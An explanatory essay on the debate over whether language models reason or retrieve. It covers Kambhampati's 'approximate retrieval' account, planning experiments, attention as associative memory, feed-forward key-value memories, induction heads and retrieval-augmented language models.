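# Do neural networks reason or retrieve? The "approximate retrieval" account of language models

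## What is the dispute about?

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. These models now answer exam questions, write software and prove theorems, and researchers disagree about how. Some think the models rebuild answers from patterns in their training text, while others think they have learned steps of reasoning that also work on problems unlike any in that text. The disagreement is about what happens inside the network, so it persists even among people who accept the same test scores.

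A small problem shows the difference between reasoning and retrieval. Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in Showing. In which city was Russ's spouse born? Balesni, Korbak and Evans invented facts like these for an experiment in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), so that no existing text could contain the answer.

Suppose, though, that some training text did mention "Russ's spouse, a native of Showing". A model that rebuilds that phrase gives the right answer without having to identify Hay. Now suppose that one text states that Russ married Hay, an unrelated text states that Hay was born in Showing, and no text states both. To answer reliably, the model has to get from Russ to Hay and from Hay to Showing. The answer is then a deduction, because it must be true if the two facts are. Researchers call this a two-hop question, and they call Hay, whom the question doesn't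 name, the bridge entity.

According to the retrieval account, language models mostly rebuild familiar text when they appear to reason. Its best-known advocate is Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University with a background in automated planning. Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, named the process "approximate retrieval", meaning that the model reconstructs a likely completion word by word without looking up an exact stored copy. A model can thus combine fragments of many texts into an answer that appears nowhere in the training text, and that answer will often be right when the problem resembles common ones. On this view, such success does not usually come from a general procedure, so models should have trouble when a problem keeps its logic but loses its familiar wording.

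According to the reasoning account, training leaves the network with steps it can apply to new material. "Find the spouse, then find the spouse's birthplace" works for Russ as it does for anyone else. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said in *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, a 2026 Quanta Magazine essay on the dispute, that "the model is reasoning like a human would". The account does not depend on this comparison with people. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a test in which a model was asked for the capital of the state where Dallas is located. Researchers found a representation of Texas active inside the model before it answered "Austin". When they replaced it with a representation of California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". A stored question-and-answer pair would not produce that change, although Anthropic adds that its method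 captures only a fraction of the model's computation.

Few people hold either account in a pure form. Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that what reasoning models do lies "somewhere in the middle" between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. Starting from the reasoning side, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that crude and sophisticated mechanisms coexist in a single model. Much of the dispute is about which kind of mechanism produces a model's answers to which problems.

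### How a language model produces text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for non-specialists, puts the typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Given some text, the network assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. In Barolo's example, after "The study found that", it might give 8% to "participants", 6% to "women" and 5% to "men", and spread the rest over thousands of others. A program then picks one token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the network again. It repeats this several hundred times to produce a page of prose.

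The probabilities come from pretraining. Developers run the network over trillions of tokens of web pages, books, computer code and scientific papers, and at each position it predicts the next token. The lower the probability it gave to the token that actually follows, the larger the penalty. An automatic procedure then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, to reduce the penalty. Nobody labels the text or writes in rules about spouses or birthplaces.

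A language model does predict the next token, but this doesn't settle the dispute. Beckmann and Queloz point out that we can infer little from the training objective about how a network meets it. One way to predict is to count, as an n-gram model does when it tallies how often "dog" and "cat" each follow "The best pet is a". Training favours whatever lowers the penalty, so a network may also learn to keep track of who is married to whom when that makes the next word easier to predict.

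Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer, which is a stack of layers. Each token enters the stack as a list of numbers, and each layer revises the list by adding a value to each number. The list at a given layer is the token's hidden state. Because it accumulates the contributions of all the layers below, some works, including *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), also call it the residual stream. Models have from 12 to more than 100 layers, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 126.

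Each layer has an attention part followed by a feed-forward part. (Many papers call these parts layers too.) Attention moves information between tokens. For each token, it scores the earlier ones for relevance and mixes in information from those that score high. This gives "bank" one hidden state in a sentence about a river and another in a sentence about a deposit. The feed-forward part works on one token at a time. It combines what attention has gathered and adds associated information stored in the weights during training. In Beckmann and Queloz's example, attention brings "Golden Gate" to the token "Bridge". The feed-forward part then turns the combination into a representation of that particular bridge, and can add that it is in San Francisco. After the final layer, the network uses the last token's hidden state to compute the probabilities for the next token.

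If a model has to answer the question about Russ in one word, it can combine the two facts only while working up this stack. Researchers call this latent reasoning because the model doesn't write out any intermediate step.

A model can instead write the steps down. It might write "The person Russ is married to, Hay, was born in Showing" before giving its final answer. Such text is called a chain of thought. It changes the computation because each token the model writes becomes input for the tokens that follow. Once the model has written "Hay", it only has to find the birthplace. Researchers discovered the effect in 2022, when a few worked examples, or just the instruction to think step by step, raised the scores of ordinary language models on simple logic and math problems.

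Reasoning models do this routinely. OpenAI announced the first, o1, in September 2024. Its developers added a stage of reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that makes rewarded outputs more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that in mathematics and programming the reward can come from an automatic check, because answers are either correct or incorrect. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), this training led o1 to break hard steps into simpler ones and to try a different approach when one was failing. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for the strongest American high-school students, o1 averaged 74% with a single attempt at each problem, while GPT-4o, an ordinary OpenAI language model, averaged 12%.

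The retrieval account can also explain a jump of that size, even though it looks like evidence for reasoning. Kambhampati compares the written steps to mumbling to oneself to jog the memory. In his view, they add text to the input that makes a correct continuation easier to retrieve.

### Copying, recalling, applying, deriving

Arguments about "memorisation" and "reasoning" often go wrong because the two words cover at least four different things.

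The clearest kind of retrieval is copying a training text. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tested for it by giving a model 64 tokens of a passage from its training data and checking whether it produced the next 48. Recalling a fact is a looser kind of retrieval. In their example, a model learns the specific fact that "Paris is the capital of France" from its training text, but it doesn't have to repeat any particular sentence in which the fact appeared.

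A learned method, unlike a recalled fact, can be applied to new cases. Someone who has learned to add can add two numbers that nobody has added before. Deriving a conclusion means reaching a statement that follows from the premises and that the model had not already stored. In the Russ problem, "Hay was born in Showing" is a recalled fact, "find the spouse, then the birthplace" is a learned method, and "Russ's spouse was born in Showing" is a derived conclusion, provided that no training text stated it.

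A model may learn a method from its training text and still do more than remember when it applies that method. People learn long division from a teacher, for example, and can then work out answers they haven't memorized. Merullo and colleagues allow for this in arithmetic and logic, where a model may remember the rules but use them to make new inferences.

The opposite mistake is to assume that any general method is sound. A model might answer birthplace questions with the city that appears most often near the person's name in its training text. This method can be applied to new names and will often give the right answer. But it doesn't derive the answer, since the answer would stay the same if Russ had married someone else. So evidence that a model has learned something general doesn't show that it deduces.

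Hardly anyone doubts that language models copy and recall. The dispute is over methods and conclusions. Kambhampati suspects that reasoning models mostly learn from examples to imitate what the steps of an algorithm look like, rather than learning the algorithm itself. His opponents think that models do learn at least some of the algorithms.

Approximate retrieval is easily confused with retrieval-augmented generation, a common technique in commercial products. In retrieval-augmented generation, a separate program searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant passages to the model's input. Users can open those documents and check them. In approximate retrieval, the model produces everything from its weights, without a search program or documents. Kambhampati contrasts this with databases, which return exactly what they store. A model that works by approximate retrieval cannot guarantee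 that it will reproduce a text from its training, but because its retrieval is inexact, it can produce sentences nobody has written before. Retrieval-augmented generation also does not settle whether models reason, because even if a search program found the page about Russ's marriage and the page about Hay's birth, someone or something would still have to combine the information.

### Why a right answer does not settle it

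A language model's answer looks the same whether the model worked it out or retrieved it. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, that holds an enormous table of possible inputs with a ready-made reply to each. Its conversation could pass for intelligent even though the machine never worked anything out. No language model is a table of that kind, but the example shows that correct output does not reveal the process that produced it.

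Kambhampati gives a more everyday example. Interviewers used to ask job candidates why manhole covers are round. The first candidate asked this had to think, but a good answer now mostly shows that the candidate has studied lists of interview questions. A language model's training text contains more of these lists than any candidate could read.

Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, describes a test of GPT-4 in her essay *Can Large Language Models Reason?* Horace He, then an undergraduate researcher at Cornell, reported that the model solved ten out of ten programming challenges published before 2021, around when its training data ended, and none out of ten published later. Anyone who saw only the older ten would have thought the model was an excellent programmer. Twenty problems is a small sample, and the later ones may have been harder, but such a wide gap is hard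 to explain without memorisation.

Wrong answers can also mislead. Balesni and colleagues warn that a model may fail a two-hop question because the experimenters taught it the facts in an artificial way, and may succeed because the two facts appeared together in its pretraining text. Reading the chain of thought doesn't solve the problem either, because the written steps may not match the computation that produced the answer.

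In 2026 more striking evidence appeared on both sides. In May a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The solution cannot have been in its training text. The following month, *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor et al., 2026) reported that nine models answered 84.9% of well-known riddles correctly, but only 50.7% of the same riddles after small changes had removed the trick and left a plain question. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the nine models answered with extended thinking switched off, whereas OpenAI's model wrote a long chain of thought. One of the nine, Gemini 3.1 Pro, still answered most of the altered riddles correctly.

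Bubeck finds it more productive to ask what the models can do than to argue about how they do it. Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that the question of how matters in practice, because you cannot trust a system unless it gets "the right answer for the right reason". If a model succeeds only where a problem resembles its training text, its record on familiar problems is a poor guide to how it will do on unfamiliar ones. A checker can catch the failures in mathematics and programming, but no such checker exists for most other questions people ask these models.

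## What does the "approximate retrieval" account claim?

Kambhampati came to the retrieval account through automated planning, a field in which a program can check every answer. A planning problem has a starting situation, a goal and a list of permitted actions, and the solver has to find a sequence of those actions that reaches the goal. In Blocksworld, the standard toy example, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. Suppose a yellow block sits on an orange one, a red block sits on a blue one, and the goal is to have the orange block on the red one. The solver has to move the yellow block first.

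In 2022 Kambhampati's group gave such problems to GPT-3, which did badly. A year later GPT-4 solved about a third of them. Either GPT-4 had begun to plan, or it had become better at retrieving plans. Kambhampati argued for retrieval, first in a 2023 post on the Communications of the ACM blog and then at more length in a 2024 essay, which is the best-known statement of the retrieval account.

### The argument, premise by premise

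An n-gram model predicts the nth token of a sequence from the n − 1 tokens before it. Kambhampati starts from the premise that language models are "n-gram models on steroids". On this view, GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, is roughly a 3,001-gram model, because it predicted each token from about 3,000 earlier ones.

This is correct as a description of the model's inputs and outputs. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* treats a transformer as a finite-order Markov kernel, a rule that turns a context of limited length into probabilities for the next token. But a classical n-gram model would have to count how often each context occurs, which is impossible for contexts of 3,000 tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 50,000^3,000 possible contexts of that length, a number with more than 14,000 digits, so almost every long context is new to the model. The network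 must therefore treat new contexts as similar to old ones in some respect. The premise doesn't specify which respect, and the two sides disagree about it.

Kambhampati's next premise is that a model rebuilds its answer word by word and doesn't check the result. In the slides for a 2024 talk, *Can LLMs Reason & Plan?*, he says provocatively that models only ever hallucinate, and that some of their hallucinations happen to be true. He likens this to System 1, psychologist Daniel Kahneman's name for fast, intuitive thinking, as opposed to the slow, deliberate System 2.

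Principled reasoning often needs search. A planning program may have to try thousands of sequences of actions before one works, and harder problems take it longer, whereas a language model spends about the same time on every token. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) illustrate this mismatch with the question of whether a theorem follows from given premises in first-order logic. No procedure can settle every such question in a finite time, but a model will answer yes or no to any of them in the time it takes to write one word, so it must be guessing in at least the hard cases.

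The argument is good but narrower than it seems. It doesn't apply to questions that need hardly any search, such as the one about Russ's spouse. And a model that writes a chain of thought can spend more time on a harder problem by writing more. Kambhampati and colleagues replied in a footnote that chain-of-thought prompting changes the question the model has to answer. That was fair in early 2024, when users often supplied worked examples with the question, but it is much less convincing for reasoning models, which write out steps without such help.

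The last premise concerns fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of one task. Kambhampati's group prepared 1,000 solved Blocksworld problems and fine-tuned GPT-3 on most of them. The fine-tuned model solved 122 of 600 test problems, about 20%. A much higher score would not have changed Kambhampati's mind, because he thinks fine-tuning turns a planning task into a memory task. In the slides, he mocks the practice by describing a recipe in which an ordinary planning program solves a trillion Blocksworld problems, GPT-4 is fine-tuned on the solutions, and GPT-4 then guesses the answer to a problem that the program could have solved directly.

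Kambhampati concludes that a rising score shows better retrieval unless a test rules that out. In his own test, his group obfuscated planning problems by giving the actions and objects arbitrary names. Ordinary planning programs did as well as before, but GPT-4's score fell almost to zero. The case depends heavily on this result because the premises only give reasons to doubt that a model plans, while the experiment is evidence that GPT-4 didn't.

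### A model that proposes and a program that checks

A model that guesses well but can't verify its guesses can be paired with something else that checks them. Kambhampati and colleagues call their version of this LLM-Modulo. The model reads the problem and proposes a plan, and a set of critics examines it. Hard critics test whether the plan is correct. For Blocksworld, the hard critic can be VAL, an existing program that checks a plan against the formal rules of the domain. Soft critics judge qualities such as style or fit with a user's preferences, and they can be language models themselves. A controller adds the critics' objections to the next prompt, either as a simple "try again" or in as much detail as a list of every error. The process repeats until all the hard critics accept the plan.

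Any plan the system outputs is then correct, provided that the hard critics are sound and have the right rules. The system may never output a plan, though, because the model may never propose a correct one.

Kambhampati keeps people out of this loop because someone who knows the answer can unintentionally steer the model towards it with hints. The horse Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic in a similar way, by reacting to his questioners' unconscious cues. Kambhampati doesn't trust the model to check its own answers either. A system that retrieves its criticisms in the same way as its solutions may be no better at checking solutions than at finding them, even though checking is often easier. His group tested GPT-4 on graph colouring, which involves colouring a set of points so that no two linked points match. GPT-4 was no better at checking colourings than at producing them. When it criticised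 its own answers, the results got worse because it rejected correct colourings that it had already found.

The framework has a good record. Kambhampati and colleagues point to FunSearch, which found new mathematical results by writing programs, and AlphaGeometry, which solves olympiad geometry problems. Both pair a language model with an outside checker. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Yiu (2026) tested models on tracking rearrangements. They scored 76–94% with outside tools and 17–42% with only a chain of thought. But these successes are weak evidence for the retrieval account, since a model that reasoned imperfectly would also benefit from a checker.

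### How the claim changed after 2024

The release of o1 in September 2024 changed Kambhampati's position. That month Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, discussed o1 under the heading "From Approximate Retrieval to Approximate Reasoning". *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), a follow-up in October, called o1 "fundamentally different in nature from previous LLMs". An early version of o1 solved 53% of the obfuscated Blocksworld problems without a worked example, while none of the older models in the comparison reached 1%.

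Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam (2025), in *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*, then explained such results in a way that fits the retrieval account more closely. Developers start with a model that finds a correct solution at least once in several attempts. A checker picks out the correct attempts, and training makes the model more likely to produce text like them. After many rounds, the model often solves problems on the first try that used to take many tries and a checker. The paper describes this as "iteratively compiling reasoning into retrieval". In effect, developers have moved LLM-Modulo's checker from the time of use to training.

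A model has to be trained in rounds because, after learning to multiply numbers of one length, it soon gets worse as the numbers grow longer. Each round extends what Kambhampati calls the inference horizon, the longest problem whose steps the model can follow. This horizon had become central to the account by July 2026, when he gave his "somewhere in the middle" verdict on reasoning models. He told Quanta Magazine that the models have "no extra magic" beyond more specific training. Newer models have extended the horizon, though unevenly.

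In 2024 Kambhampati saw no compelling reason to believe that language models reason at all. He now allows that they may do something between retrieval and reasoning, and expects them to fail more on long problems than on reworded ones.

He also has a more definite view of the chain of thought. A text A that the model adds to a task T is useful whenever

P(correct answer given T and A) > P(correct answer given T alone).

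This condition doesn't require A to be a sound argument, or even to be readable, which is the idea behind his comparison with mumbling to jog one's memory. *Frontier models can recover up to 65% of facts they can't directly recall* (Dickson, 2026) offers some support for this idea. It describes research at Google and the Technion in which GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the tested facts but failed to recall about a third without extra reasoning. When the models thought longer, they recovered many of the facts they had missed. Writing can evidently help a model remember, though it may also do other things.

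Kambhampati cites *The Illusion of Thinking* (Farajtabar and colleagues, 2025) as evidence for the horizon. In that paper, Apple researchers gave reasoning models puzzles that could be made harder without changing their logic. Beyond a certain complexity, accuracy collapsed completely, and the models wrote less even though they had room to write more. Bubeck calls the results "wrong". He attributes them to a training quirk in models that are now obsolete and says models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem, adding that "it would be interesting to revisit those results".

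Yiu's measurements suggest that language models do have some horizon. On tasks that require tracking a changing state, the unaided accuracy of twelve models fell to 50% at between 19 and 31 steps. This doesn't prove that they retrieve, because a solver that knows the right method but slips on 3% of steps would also get through 23 steps without an error only about half the time. Yiu finds that errors accumulate faster than a constant slip rate would explain, and attributes this to limits of the attention mechanism. Fine-tuning the models on ideal solutions raised accuracy by less than three percentage points. This seems to count against Kambhampati's explanation, because if the models failed for lack of examples, supplying examples should have helped more.

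### Texts, programs or circuits

Other researchers also describe language models as stores, but they disagree about what the models store. Kambhampati mostly has text in mind, while the AI researcher François Chollet describes a model as primarily a database of programs.

*How I think about LLM prompt engineering* (Chollet, 2023) takes the idea from word2vec, a 2013 Google system that represented each word as a list of numbers. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gave roughly the list for "queen". The system had thus learned a male-to-female operation that worked on many words. Chollet thinks language models contain millions of far more complex operations, which he calls vector programs. If a user asks a model to rewrite a poem "in the style of Shakespeare", the request to rewrite in a style selects a program, which takes the poem and "Shakespeare"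 as inputs. Similar programs lie close together, so a different wording can select a slightly different program, or one that lies between two others.

Chollet concedes a good deal to the reasoning account. When a model runs a program on a new poem, it retrieves only a learned method, which it applies to produce a result that nobody stored. But Chollet denies that the model understands the task and chooses a method to suit it. In his view, the wording of the prompt determines which program the model runs. He argues that if models understood a request, users wouldn't have to search for the phrasing that works best.

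Some writers on AI safety picture a model as a giant lookup table of circuits, small pieces of the network that each carry out a short operation. An input selects some of these circuits, and the output of one can feed another. The number of layers limits how many steps each circuit can run, but a chain of thought can use many circuits in turn. Blockhead's table, by contrast, contains ready-made replies. Like these models, a computer chip consists of simple parts that feed one another, and it can run any algorithm that fits in its memory, so the description leaves open whether a model reasons.

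### What would count against it

Because "retrieval" can mean any of these things, the account can be a bold claim or a nearly empty one.

On a strong reading of the account, models only reassemble pieces of text. If so, they should reliably fail when a problem loses its familiar wording, and they should not compute intermediate results and use them. This is hard to reconcile with o1's 53% score on obfuscated problems, or with an Anthropic experiment in which replacing a model's internal representation of Texas with that of California changed its answer to Sacramento.

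On a middle reading, models retrieve methods or parts of methods and combine them, but mostly lack general procedures that work at any length. Such models can solve new problems, but they should fail when a problem is much longer than those in training or needs a method that training didn't supply, even if every step is easy. Kambhampati's 2026 position fits this reading, and Chollet's is close to it.

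In its weak form, the account claims that models do best on tasks that resemble their training data. Tom Cunningham's *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) makes the stronger claim that a model will succeed "if and only if its training data contains sufficiently similar tasks". This rules out very little until someone specifies how similar is sufficient. More testably, Cunningham expects a task's rarity to predict a model's success better than it predicts a person's. A typical person might play chess somewhat better than "chmess", a version with altered rules, while a typical model should play chess far better. But he also says models can succeed on rare tasks that break down easily into common ones, such as a request to both multiply 132 by 832 and name the capital of Bolivia.

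With that allowance, critics can fairly charge that nothing could refute the account. Advocates can attribute any failure on an unfamiliar problem to retrieval, and explain any success by saying that the problem resembled something in training or broke down into familiar parts. They can answer the charge only by predicting in advance when a model will fail. Kambhampati did so with obfuscation, and he could do so again by naming the length at which a particular model should fail. But the leading companies don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't easily tell what is unfamiliar to a model.

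The reasoning account has a similar weakness. In reply to a paper about the limits of current models, Interconnects' *The rise of reasoning machines* objects that individual failures "cannot be a proof of absence". This is true, but someone who excuses every failure this way is no longer making predictions either.

Another objection concerns the n-gram premise. *Against LLM Reductionism*, a 2023 essay by Erich Grunewald, criticises descriptions of language models as "just" autocomplete or "just" lookup tables, and points to evidence that they can learn general algorithms even from next-token prediction. Kambhampati can reply that anyone who claims a model reasons has the burden of proof. But "the model retrieves" is also a claim about the mechanism, so it needs just as much evidence.

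People also rely on remembered cases, as Kambhampati's own manhole-cover example shows. He answers this objection with an experiment in which his group asked five volunteers to solve one obfuscated Blocksworld problem each, for $10 plus another $15 if their plan was correct. All five succeeded, whereas GPT-4 had solved 1 of 600 without a worked example. Kambhampati concludes that people have a System 2 but often don't want to use it. Five people are too few to establish a success rate, but the gap between them and GPT-4 is very large. The comparison is much weaker for o1, which solved about half of such problems.

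Bubeck, of OpenAI, replies to the claim that a model needs an outside checker. Quanta Magazine asked him whether the model that solved the unit distance problem had relied on anything beyond its chain of thought, such as Lean, a program that verifies proofs. Bubeck said it had not, and that "when humans reason, we don't use Lean". If so, a model can find a correct proof of a hard new result without consulting a checker, which Kambhampati's 2024 position gave little reason to expect. On his later view, the checking had already happened during training. Kambhampati accepts the achievement, and told the magazine that "we are in wondrous times", but he disputes that the text the model wrote on the way to the proof shows how it got there.

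## In what sense does a transformer retrieve?

"Retrieve" describes both main parts of a transformer layer surprisingly well, although no part of a transformer is a database. The mathematics behind this isn't controversial, but people disagree about how much it implies, because every step of a computation can be a lookup even if the answer isn't stored anywhere.

### Attention as a soft lookup

When a program looks something up in a table, it finds the key equal to its query and returns the value next to that key. Attention works similarly with lists of numbers, but it doesn't need an exact match. The network computes a query, a key and a value from each token's hidden state. To update a token, it compares that token's query q with the key kᵢ of every token up to that point.

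In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, the match score is a dot product. The network multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the results and divides by the square root of the lists' length d. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted sum of the values:

sᵢ = q·kᵢ / √d

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

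output = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Suppose three tokens have match scores of 4, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, so the weights are about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. The output is almost exactly the first token's value, as if the network had looked it up. Dividing the scores by 4 changes the weights to about 0.54, 0.26 and 0.20, and the output becomes a blend that may not resemble any of the three values. The same formula can therefore produce anything from near-exact lookup to averaging, and training determines where in that range a particular match falls.

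This formula also describes an associative memory, a system in which a partial or damaged pattern brings up the stored pattern most like it. John Hopfield described a network of this kind in 1982. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, devised a modern version that works with continuous numbers instead of binary ones. If the columns of a matrix X are the stored patterns and ξ is the network's current state, one update is

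ξ_new = X softmax(β Xᵀξ)

When β = 1/√d, this is the attention formula, where ξ is the query and the stored patterns are both the keys and the values. A transformer adds learned transformations that make its queries, keys and values differ. *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) specifies that the match is exact for a single attention unit without these transformations.

β has the same effect as the division by 4 in the example, so a smaller β means more blending. Ramsauer and colleagues proved that one update comes very close to a stored pattern if that pattern is different enough from the rest. If several patterns are similar, the network can settle on their average, and if none stands out, it settles near the average of all the patterns. The classical network could hold about 0.138d patterns with small errors, while the capacity of the new one grows exponentially with d. But when Ramsauer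 and colleagues examined trained transformers, they found mostly averaging, over all tokens in the first layers and over groups of tokens in the higher ones. This fits the word "approximate" rather well.

Later work has extended the equivalence without changing its meaning much. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) derives attention as a limiting case of a broader family of Hopfield networks. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) treats the resemblance to memory in the brain's cortex as only a functional analogy.

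For the retrieval account, the equivalence's more important limitation is that the "stored patterns" in attention are the tokens of the current text. If a user has typed "Hay was born in Showing", attention can fetch "Showing" from the prompt. Kambhampati's claim is about the training text, which attention cannot search.

### Feed-forward layers as stored patterns

The feed-forward part of a layer has keys and values too, and these do come from training. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write it as

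FF(x) = f(x·Kᵀ)·V

Here x is the token's hidden state, each row of K is a key, and each row of V is the corresponding value. The function f sets negative match scores to zero. The output is again a weighted sum of values, but the weights needn't add up to 1.

To find out what the keys respond to, Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 key-value pairs in each layer. They sampled 160 keys, collected the 25 training passages that matched each key most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns in them. The students found at least one pattern for every key. A key in the first layer responded to passages ending in the word "substitutes", one in layer 13 to passages ending in a range of times, and one in layer 16 to passages about television shows.

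In the upper layers, the values were related to what came next in those passages. For up to 3.5% of the pairs, the value's top-ranked token was the one that followed the key's best-matching passage, compared with 0.0004% for random guessing.

This is partly a memory of the training text, but a typical input activated hundreds of pairs in a layer at once. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top token was not the top token of any single pair in it, so the layer's output was a combination that no one pair contained. The exceptions were often common words such as "the" and "of", which a single pair might well store.

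*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared the key-value pairs in these layers with a newer method, sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks that researchers train to split hidden states into readable components. The model's own key-value pairs were nearly as readable, which supports Geva's description.

### Lookups that build on other lookups

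Attention consists of several heads, each of which does a lookup with its own queries, keys and values. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, studies a pair of heads that together complete a repeated pattern. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", these heads make "sat" more likely to come next.

The first head, in a lower layer, copies information about each token into the token after it, so the hidden state of "sat" records that "cat" came before. The second head, called an induction head, sits in a higher layer and uses this information in its keys. Its query comes from the latest token, "cat", and matches tokens that came after "cat". The best match is "sat", so the head raises the probability of that word. A single lookup would not be enough, since matching "cat" with "cat" would lead only to the earlier "cat".

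Induction heads follow the rule that if B followed A earlier in the text, B is likely to follow A again, whatever A and B are. Olsson and colleagues identify these heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, which the model can't have memorised. They stress that the heads carry out a simple algorithm and don't store a table of n-gram statistics. Both sides of the dispute can cite this result, because the heads only match and copy, but the procedure they learn in training works on entirely new material. It is still not deduction, because nothing guarantees that the pattern will repeat.

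Olsson and colleagues suspect that looser versions of induction heads, which match similar rather than identical tokens, explain most of a model's ability to learn from its prompt. They followed 34 transformers through training and switched off attention heads more than 50,000 times. Induction heads formed abruptly, just as the models became much better at using earlier text. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced this ability, but for large models the evidence was only correlational.

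*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that switching off the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on an artificial sequence task, while switching off as many other heads made little difference. A model with 3 billion parameters also got much worse but stayed above chance, so something else in it must have helped. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) shows how training produces an induction head in a simplified transformer, and that the training time this takes grows with the square of the length of the text.

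### Replacing the network with an explicit search

If a model mostly retrieves, a program that explicitly searches the training text should predict many of the same tokens. Researchers tested several such programs between 2019 and 2024. The models were tiny by current standards, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

The purest form of retrieval uses no neural network. In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) indexed 5 trillion tokens so that a program could count any phrase in milliseconds. The program finds the longest stretch at the end of a text that also occurs in the index, and predicts whatever followed it there. They tested it with 360 billion of those tokens, after removing training documents that overlapped too much with the test documents. It correctly predicted 47% of the tokens in human-written documents, compared with 29% for an ordinary 5-gram model. When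 the matching stretch was at least 15 tokens long, it was right more than 75% of the time. It was good at finishing words like "hippopotamus" and phrases like "born in", but poor at recalling facts. The 47% measures how predictable human writing is, but doesn't show how a language model predicts it.

*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) compares a transformer's predictions with the results of searching its training data. Nguyen trained a small transformer on simple children's stories and wrote several hundred rules for looking up a context in the same stories. Each rule keeps some of the last seven tokens, drops others, and replaces others with a wildcard. After "the tired dog", for example, one rule counts what follows that exact phrase, and another counts what follows "the", then any word, then "dog". For 78% of tokens, the rule closest to the model's prediction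 had the same top choice as the model. A slightly different measure of closeness gave 79%, and the figure for a larger model trained on Wikipedia was 68%.

Those numbers are high, but Nguyen picked the best rule for each token after seeing the model's prediction. With hundreds of rules to choose from, one will often agree by luck. A program that always used the longest matching phrase of up to seven tokens, without seeing the prediction, agreed with the model only 56.7% of the time. Nguyen calls the rules a description of the model, not an explanation. He also thinks that leading models go well beyond such rules, for instance when they write a rhyming poem about mathematics.

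Agreement per token is an easy standard to meet. If each token had an independent 78% chance of agreement, fewer than one in a hundred 20-token sentences would match throughout. In the solution to a maths problem, most of the words are routine, but a single wrong digit can make the answer wrong.

A hybrid method came closer to what the retrieval account has in mind. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, ran a trained network over its own training text and stored, for each of 103 million tokens, the network's hidden state and the token that came next. At test time, the program finds the 1,024 stored states nearest to the current one and lets each vote for the token that followed it, with closer states counting more. It then mixes the result with the network's own prediction:

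p(next token) = λ p_neighbours + (1 − λ) p_network

With λ = 0.25, the network's perplexity fell from 18.65 to 16.12. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model has to choose between, so lower is better. Adding a memory of recent text reduced it further, to 15.79. A network trained on 100 million tokens that could search 3 billion reached 13.73, which was better than the 15.17 reached by a network trained on all 3 billion.

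The search compares hidden states, which the network computes, so the result supports the retrieval account less strongly than it first appears to. When Khandelwal and colleagues mixed in an n-gram model, which compares only words, perplexity fell by just 0.2. The network had learned which contexts tend to have the same continuation even when their wording differs, and a nearest-neighbour search needs some such measure of similarity.

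Better prediction did not bring better reasoning either. In *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024) added the same kind of search to Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Perplexity improved on text similar to the store, as did many scores on tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review, but scores fell on most reasoning tasks. Llama 2 solved 14.8% of school maths problems in one test set on its own and 12.1% with a search of Wikipedia and other general text.

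Geng and colleagues then changed the search so that the right answer was always among the neighbours. The Llama 3 model still scored only 49.85% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts. For a question about an actor who had starred in *Stargate SG-1* and made a guest appearance in *Twin Peaks*, the search returned actors from *Stargate SG-1* and failed to combine the two conditions. This counts against the idea that finding relevant text is enough. It is weaker evidence against Kambhampati's view, because he never claimed that models search for one token at a time.

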